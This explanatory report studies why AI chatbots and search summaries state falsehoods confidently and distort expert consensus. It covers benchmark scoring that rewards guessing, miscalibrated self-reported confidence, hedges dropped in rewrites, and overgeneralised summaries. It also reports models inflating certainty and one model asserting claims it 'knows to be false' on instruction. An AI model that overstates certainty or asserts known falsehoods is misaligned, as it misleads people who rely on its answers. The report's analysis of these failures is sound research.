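# AI answers mistaken for expert consensus, and the harm to public understanding

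## What does it mean for an AI answer to pass for expert judgment?

AI chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions in fluent prose. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe, or whether a contract binds them, can easily take the answer for what doctors or lawyers generally think. Often it does roughly match what they think. In other cases the answer is false, more certain than the evidence supports, or only one side of an unresolved dispute, and nothing in the writing shows this.

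### How a model writes an answer

These answers come from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of a word). Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. After "The capital of Australia is", most of the probability should fall on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney". The model consults no documents while generating the answer. If the answer cites a journal article, the model generated that citation in the same way as the rest of the text.

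A system with retrieval turns the question into search queries, fetches documents, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. Answers can then draw on material newer than the training text, and the reader gets links to check. But the model still writes the answer by prediction, so it can misstate a passage, and the passage itself may be unreliable. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an example of the second problem from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview found an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

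Researchers use the term "hallucination" for generated content that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by any source. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reports that retrieval has made hallucinations rarer but has not eliminated them, and that the remaining errors tend to come in polished, confident language.

### Where people meet these answers

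Chatbots are the most visible source of AI answers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

AI search summaries reach even more people because they appear above ordinary search results whether or not users ask for them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July. Google had by then combined the two into one search experience. These figures measure exposure, not how many people believed what they read. Some may not have noticed that a model wrote it. Shao cites a survey in which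 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it.

Deep research agents are the third and most scholarly-looking form. They search many sources by themselves and write long reports with citations, which a reader could mistake for literature reviews.

Much of what people ask chatbots is what they once would have asked an expert or looked up in a reference book. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations are for guidance and 21.3% are for information. News is a smaller use. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder reports in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains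 low* that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

The audience is also less English-speaking than most discussion of the subject suggests. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, and that use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. In many of those places a doctor or lawyer is harder to reach, so the chatbot's answer may be the only one a person gets.

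### How experts show that they agree

Expert consensus is the position that most qualified people in a field accept. Nobody can observe it directly, so experts have developed procedures to establish it and show it to outsiders.

In medicine the usual starting point is a systematic review. The reviewers fix their question and search method in advance, collect every study that meets the criteria, judge how far bias could have affected each one, and combine the results where the studies are similar enough. A guideline panel then weighs benefits against harms and writes recommendations, usually grading the strength of each recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence behind it. The grade determines the wording. European cardiology guidelines, for example, use "may be considered" for their weakest recommendation in favour of a treatment. A patient may well read that phrase as a clear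 yes, even though clinicians who know the grading system recognise it as weak support.

Researchers can find out what experts think by asking them. They define who counts as an expert, put the same question to all of them and publish the spread of replies, including dissenting ones. Lawyers in common-law countries work from precedent. A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it until a later court overrules it or the legislature changes the law, so a careful lawyer checks for both before citing it.

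With any of these, an outsider can look up who took part, when, and usually how many disagreed. A model's answer may report the outcome correctly, but nobody reviewed the studies for that answer or voted on its wording.

### Fluency as a sign of expertise

Most people never read the review or the guideline, and would have trouble judging it if they did. They rely on indirect signs such as credentials, manner and command of the vocabulary. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that people expect fluent language from experts and often take it as evidence of technical expertise, because they have few other reliable indicators.

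Among humans, fluency is a decent sign of expertise. Someone who can talk about gravitational-wave detectors for ten minutes without a slip has probably spent years around them, since that fluency is hard to acquire any other way. It is not a reliable sign for AI models, which produce equally fluent text whether the content is right or wrong.

Collins and colleagues add that much of scientific skill is knowing what not to read. Scientists learn this over years of face-to-face contact with others in their specialty, and it lets them dismiss fringe work without much deliberation. Models lack this experience. In one test, the researchers told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a journal article about it. A neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar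 masses. Only one or two of the models flagged this problem, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected a system with such a heavy component.

This is suggestive, but not a fair sample of ordinary use. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that devising such prompts took considerable expertise, and they asked for a write-up rather than a check, which probably made objections rarer. They also concede that mainstream work dominates the internet in technical fields, so answers that follow the statistics of that text will mostly follow the mainstream too.

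Readers' trust in AI answers is usually rewarded, which makes the exceptions harder to notice. Shao points out that AI systems are more reliable where experts firmly agree and good training text is plentiful, but that they often answer questions about unsettled science as well. If both kinds of answer have the same tone, readers can't use tone to tell them apart. Experiments on readers are needed to measure how much the tone itself persuades people. Shao lists fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone as likely reasons people are persuaded, but calls this speculative.

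### Three failures, and a fourth case

An answer can misrepresent expert judgment in several ways, which call for different checks.

*Invented authority* is a source, case, guideline or expert that does not exist, or that never said what the answer attributes to it. A reader can catch a nonexistent source by looking it up, but has to read a real one to discover that the attribution is false.

*Inflated certainty* means stating a claim more firmly than its evidence or source allows. Typically the answer leaves out a hedge, a word such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a claim as uncertain. The source is real and on the right subject, so readers who check only that the link works will miss the problem.

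*Misreported agreement* is a wrong account of how far experts agree or disagree. An answer can present a divided field as united, or a fringe objection as one side of an evenly split debate. This is the hardest of the three to check, because the reader needs to know how opinion is distributed across the field, and no single source is enough to establish that.

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose Supplement A is sold to prevent migraine. Two trials have tested it, with 48 and 60 participants, and both found somewhat fewer migraine days among those who took it. In the only national guideline on the subject, the panel wrote that Supplement A "may be considered". Nine of the panel's fifteen members voted for that wording, and six wanted no recommendation. A patient asks a chatbot whether Supplement A helps.

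| Kind of answer | Wording | Relation to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Possibly. Two small trials found somewhat fewer migraine days. The national guideline has it down as something that 'may be considered', and the panel was split. Larger trials could change the picture." | Matches the trials, the guideline and the vote |
| Invented authority | "A 2023 systematic review of 14 trials found that Supplement A may reduce migraine days." | There is no such review, and only two trials exist |
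| Inflated certainty | "Supplement A reduces the number of migraine days." | Two small trials cannot carry a flat statement |
| Misreported agreement | "Neurologists agree that Supplement A may be worth trying." | Six of the fifteen panel members did not |

Both the invented review and the false report of agreement include an appropriately cautious "may", so hedged wording does not protect against either failure. The failures can also overlap. If the answer had been "the national guideline strongly recommends Supplement A", the guideline would be real, but the attribution would be false and the certainty inflated.

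Now suppose the chatbot answers, "The trials used 200 mg twice a day with food. Allow about three months before deciding whether it helps you." Assume this describes the trials correctly. The answer contains no invented source and no claim about what neurologists think, and a fact-checker would pass every line. The patient may still believe that doctors regard Supplement A as a standard treatment, because the answer went straight to the dose.

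This is the fourth case, in which the reader infers agreement from a single uniform answer. A page of ordinary search results would probably have shown a shop, a sceptical doctor and a patients' forum, so the patient would have seen the disagreement before clicking on anything, whereas a single composed answer hides it. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker test than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same text, so two matching answers are not two independent opinions. Tests that score each statement as true or false will not detect this problem, because the answer leaves out the disagreement and the reader infers the consensus.

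### Truth, calibration and tone

Discussions of AI accuracy often run together three properties that can come apart.

Truth belongs to a single claim. Either Supplement A prevents some migraines or it does not, whatever anyone has written about it.

Calibration belongs to a system over many answers. It is the match between confidence, whether the system states it or researchers estimate it from the model's probabilities, and how often the answers are right. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies

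$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every level of confidence $p$. Of the answers to which it gives 70%, seven in ten are right. A single answer cannot show whether a system is calibrated, just as one wet day cannot show whether a forecaster's "70% chance of rain" was well judged.

Tone is how certain the wording sounds. It is the only one of the three that a reader can see on the page, and it may not match the other two. A model that gives 1,000 answers with an estimated confidence of 70% each, and gets 700 of them right, is perfectly calibrated. But if it phrases all 1,000 as flat assertions, readers can't tell from the wording which 300 are false. Adding "may" to every answer wouldn't help, because the wording still wouldn't distinguish one answer from another. The wording is useful to a reader only if it varies with the model's confidence, and that confidence varies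 with the odds of being right.

A true claim can therefore also show inflated certainty. If a trial with 3,000 participants later shows that Supplement A works, the flat statement in the table will prove correct. A patient who relied on it will still have been lucky, because the statement overstated what anyone knew at the time.

### Falsehood without a liar

Disinformation is deliberate falsehood. Shao uses "misinformation" more broadly, for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. An AI hallucination therefore counts as misinformation, but Shao argues that it is a distinct kind, because it comes from a system that has no beliefs about the subject and no aim of deceiving anyone, rather than from a person who is mistaken, biased or lying.

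Shao's framework borrows the terms supply and demand from communication research. Supply covers how the falsehood arises: gaps and errors in the training data, a training process that outsiders cannot inspect, and filters that miss subtle mistakes. Shao compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through when the holes line up. Demand covers how people receive the falsehood, as individuals, in groups and through institutions. Keeping hallucination separate matters in practice because many existing remedies, including fact-checking, assume a communicator with a motive. People make the same assumption when they ask who gains from a story, but nobody gained from the one about microscopic bees.

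Shao goes further and calls hallucinations structurally inevitable as long as models work by predicting the next piece of text. The distinction does not depend on this claim. A system can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known, and how often it does so depends partly on how its developers trained it.

Shao acknowledges that the boundary between AI error and human falsehood is blurred in places. Users contribute to some errors with vague or contradictory prompts, and well-meant guardrails produce others. People can also use a model to mislead on purpose, as Collins and colleagues demonstrated by setting up chatbots to present fringe physics as accepted science. Even when nobody has lied, the companies are not cleared of responsibility, because they chose goals for their systems that are not the same as truth. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder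 of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines", whose makers optimise them for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion.

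## Why do language models state false things confidently?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first, pretraining, trains a model to predict text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Pretraining produces the false statements. Post-training removes many of them, but it can preserve or even strengthen the model's tendency to answer when it is unsure.

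### Rare facts and plausible wording

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote. This works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, so models seldom misspell words. But a model can't infer a birthday from a person's name or job. After processing thousands of biographies, it can still write a normal sentence that gives a specific birthday for anyone. Whether the date is right depends on whether it appeared in the training text often enough for the model to learn it.

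In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and two placed him at the wrong university.

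They then show mathematically that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. Any language model can double as a judge of whether a statement is valid: count the statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{rate of false output} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements} \;-\; \text{corrections}$$

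One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures a weak form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. So a base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The model should get Einstein's birthday right because it appears so often. The dose in a small trial or the date of a minor court ruling is much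 more like a private person's birthday, which may appear only once.

Real training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. The theory barely addresses these. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a "fact" is any statement in the body of documents the training text comes from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces something absent from Wikipedia, and any Wikipedia error it repeats counts as a fact. The theory therefore explains why models depart from their sources, but doesn't address whether those sources reflect what experts think.

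### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most of these benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, as it is for students taking a multiple-choice exam without negative marking.

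Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks. Nine marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. On tests like these, a model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses when unsure.

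Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. Take a model with a 60% chance of being right and a threshold of 75%. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so guessing scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, against 0 for abstaining. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The same model should guess under a laxer rule:

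| Threshold $t$ | Deduction for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at $p$ = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and it shows that a developer seeking high benchmark scores should want a model that guesses. But it doesn't show how much of the guessing in actual products comes from that pressure. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which can choose its own training targets regardless of what public leaderboards reward.

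Some evidence for this trade-off comes from released products. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compared two Anthropic models on a factual recall test. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but it also declined to answer less often. The published figures imply that the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Under ordinary marking, which does not penalize wrong answers, the newer model would score higher. The company deducts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and on that scale the two models tied.

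Anthropic found the same pattern in its tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

### What human raters reward

Much post-training relies on human ratings. People compare answers and pick the better one, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that model scores highly. This would reward truth if raters could check every claim. When they can't, they have to judge an answer by how it reads, and an assured, complete answer looks better than a hesitant one.

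In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If a chatbot describes a conclusion, a rater with no time to look for the study sees the same words whether or not the study exists, and so gives the same rating. Mason and Anand prove that, with feedback like this, no training method can teach a model to answer when the study exists and abstain when it doesn't.

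The proof alone does not show that raters favour bluffing, because a rater could mark both answers down. Mason and Anand therefore add that supervisors typically prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which they call an empirical observation but do not support with data. They also exempt annotators who have enough time to check thoroughly, and outsiders can't easily find out how many such annotators a company employs.

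Kalai and colleagues reprint more direct evidence, OpenAI's 2023 charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that uses rewards) and less so afterwards. But the charts use the probabilities the model gave the answer letters A to D, which don't directly measure tone, and they can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of other rewards.

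Grading can also favour completeness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of this in HealthBench, a test that scores health answers against rubrics written by physicians. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so a developer could raise the score just by making the model say more. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length. On the clinician version, GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters an answer, and the deduction cut its score from 57.2 to 51.8. A rubric is not a human preference, so this is only an analogy.

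However, training on human feedback also reduces some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of those, but they would have to look up Dr. Yamamoto. I don't think ratings are the only cause of confident errors. They probably help where raters know the answer and help least with obscure claims. The argument that ratings make models sound surer rests more on reasoning about how the training works than on measurement.

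### Asking a model how sure it is

Asking a chatbot how confident it is can be an unreliable precaution. Mason and Anand tested this on four small open models from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions covered familiar facts, such as the capital of France, odd but true facts, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings, and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models' stated confidence was moderate when they answered correctly and highest when they were fabricating.

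Mason and Anand summarise this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen fabricated one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the fabricated answer usually came with the higher confidence.

The result is striking, but Mason and Anand give no sample size, protocol or results table for the test. Small models also may not resemble the ones most people use.

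Work on larger models found that stated confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 exam questions ranging from high school to PhD level. Stated confidence changed much less than accuracy did. GPT-4o got 94.8% of high-school biology questions right, with an average gap of 2.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On expert-level chemistry it got 35% right, and the gap was 48.5 points. That gap fell to 16.1 points when the researchers asked it to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, separately from answering them.

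Xu and colleagues also found that the models reported more confidence when told to play an expert than when told to play a layman, though their accuracy was similar. The confidence they reported therefore depended at least partly on the role they were given, much as the tone of their prose does.

Neither study tested self-reports from the most capable current models. Mason and Anand did examine some much larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, but only for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next pieces of text. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757 in the small models and 0.65 to 0.88 in five others. So a model contains usable information about its uncertainty even when its self-report is misleading, but someone reading a chatbot's answer never sees that information.

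Entropy also fails to detect invented citations. The small models generated invented references with less apparent uncertainty than real ones, probably because making up a reference in the usual format is easier than reproducing the specific details of a real one.

A model may confidently state something other than its best guess because it was instructed to. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it follows instructions to assert claims it "knows to be false" more often than other recent Claude models do.

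### What has improved in 2026

The best evidence on frontier models is indirect and comes from testing whether they decline questions they would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in fields including health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model with a rate of 50% may still answer most questions correctly.

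For Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, around the start of the year, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Converting the published figures into outcomes per hundred questions makes the models easier to compare:

| Model and date of test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
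| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, about January 2026 | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 (harder questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Wrong answers fell by more than two-thirds between the top row and the bottom row. The improvement is probably larger than that, because the October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

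Two versions of Gemini 4 are far more cautious, with hallucination rates of 4% in late 2026. Earlier in the year, the lowest rate on the board was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The drop from 88% to 4% between generations of Gemini suggests that frontier models can learn to act on their uncertainty, which fits poorly with the results from small models. But hallucination rates need to be read alongside accuracy, because a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On one earlier board, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

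These tests use difficult questions, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. The available figures for everyday use are older. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* summarises OpenAI's tests from December 2025, which used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. It reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. An AI model with web access graded the responses.

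OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as wrong. Those users were flagging failures of earlier models, so the comparison may overstate a newer model's improvement. Another test gave the models tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

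Outsiders can't fully check such results. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), two Stanford researchers complained that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Is hallucination a passing technical fault?

The improvements make this a serious objection, and Kalai and colleagues give a good argument for it. They disagree with Shao and others that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their proof applies only to base models, and a finished product doesn't have to answer every question.

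Better methods have also fixed some errors. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Retrieval can also supply rare facts that a model didn't learn.

But even with retrieval, right-or-wrong marking still favours guessing over abstaining when a search finds nothing conclusive. Newer models are not always more careful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%, even as its overall score on the test improved. Fable 5.1 moved in the same direction. A company whose customers want answers has a reason not to reward abstention too much.

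So the fault is largely fixable, but a new release may not improve on the last. Recall tests also cover only part of the problem, because they use questions with a definite right answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores degrees of error and uncertainty. A model could get every date and dosage right and still overstate how certain the evidence is or misreport how far experts agree.

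## How accurately do AI answers report what experts and sources say?

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. When researchers had Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrase the sentence, it stated that COPD was the cause. The finding and the disease both came from the original, but the model dropped the radiologist's uncertainty. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating COPD too soon.

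### What happens to "may"

The example comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured how often models change the certainty of a text that they are supposed to restate. Let $c(x)$ be how certain a text $x$ sounds, from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the difference is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

and *certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ is not zero. This counts understatement as well as overstatement, and it ignores whether the claim is true.

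The researchers could not measure $c$ from the text itself, so they estimated the difference between the two texts directly. They gave both texts, with the labels hidden, to another model, GPT-5.4 mini, and had it rate which was more certain on a five-point scale. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted contradictory ratings as a tie. To check the model's ratings, they had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs.

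People often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded surer, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's judgments correlated with the average human rating better than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). The measure is still noisy, and many readers would miss some of the shifts it detects.

The main test used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence and also rewrote it for a different audience, with the science written as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology for a patient. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models were the small, cheap versions. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the source's.

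| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The models distorted findings most when writing news. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite used the phrasing of science journalism, with verbs such as "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "we find". Journalists also remove hedges, but apparently less often. By the same measure, the human-written news versions of these findings differed from the originals 23.9% of the time. The comparison is loose because the journalists were writing for publication, not restating single sentences on request.

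Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. With the least certain scientific findings, four of the five raised it in 50 to 75% of cases. Part of this is unavoidable, since a sentence that already hedges heavily can hardly become vaguer. But the models lowered the certainty of the most certain sentences less often, in 20 to 50% of cases.

There were exceptions. On science, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and on radiology Llama mostly lowered it. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, a clear improvement on Haiku. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version, but only 15.1% of its rewrites raised certainty, so two-thirds of its changes made the claim sound weaker. Weakening a claim also distorts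 it, and might lead a patient to ignore good advice. Whether certainty is inflated therefore depends on the model.

Repeated rewriting can make more sentences sound too certain. Belem and colleagues fed each model's paraphrase back to it for five rounds. With Claude Haiku, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat. For science sentences, most of the shift came in the first round. The radiology sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, which may explain the difference, since there were more to remove.

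When the researchers added instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and not to change the certainty, average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With the instruction about certainty, increases and decreases in certainty were roughly balanced, but about four rewrites in ten still didn't match their source.

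Tests on single sentences may also exaggerate the problem. When models restated whole abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and in full radiology reports only 2% to 5% did. In the abstracts, increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases, by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. The researchers haven't checked their method for whole documents against human readers, and they present these figures as initial evidence. All the tests also gave the model a text to restate, so they don't measure how well a chatbot conveys certainty when it answers from memory.

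### From the patients in a trial to patients in general

A summary can overstate a finding even if it keeps every "may" in the original. For example, changing "The treatment reduced migraine days in 60 patients" to "The treatment reduces migraine days" turns a result from one trial into a claim about everybody. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted a summary as overgeneralised if it turned a result about a specific group into an unquantified statement about a whole category, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation, when the original had done none of these.

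One study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which came from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. The last tests took place in March 2025, so none of the models is current. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The same instruction made broad conclusions more likely across the models as a whole, which is a problem because a careful user might add it.

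DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models overgeneralised least, in no more than 20% of cases, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

For 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the model summaries with expert-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries, while the expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. This comparison included only GPT and DeepSeek models, not the Claude models that had done best on abstracts.

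Broadening a claim isn't always a mistake. After enough trials, it is fair to say that "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks." Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were faithful to their sources, which is a reasonable standard for a summary. They didn't assess whether the evidence justified each general statement, so their percentages are not rates of false claims.

Lowering a model's temperature may not make it more faithful to its sources. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing the next piece of text. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, compared with a setting of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that setting it to zero increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20%. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so both may be right.

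Linguists call a sentence like "statins reduce the risk" a generic, because no word or number such as "some", "most" or "75%" limits it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how different readers interpret such sentences. They showed 18 research conclusions, in various wordings, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Everyone used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also gave the conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

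Biomedical researchers interpreted the generic statements about half a point more narrowly than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point broader. ChatGPT-5 also rated their credibility a full point higher than laypeople did, and laypeople rated it higher than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A model's rating shows which wordings the model associates with strong evidence, though it is not an opinion.

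The same study asked how best to report a statistically significant effect of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, and its explanations described that wording as confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the humans, choosing "this study suggests" in 56% of its runs. A scientist may mean something fairly narrow by a generic statement, but lay readers tend to take it more broadly, so a model that replaces careful wording with generics adds to the misunderstanding.

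### Does the cited page support the claim?

The links in an AI search summary are supposed to guard against this sort of drift by letting readers check the cited pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each one with the text of every page that its overview cited.

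The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% of claims did not appear in any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. In one overview, the crewed Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", but a page it cited states that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Someone who reads only the overview can't detect an error like this.

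Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the overviews, and fewer than half of the claims were supported in 2.7%. The checking seems sound, since two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The model had been too lenient in the other two.

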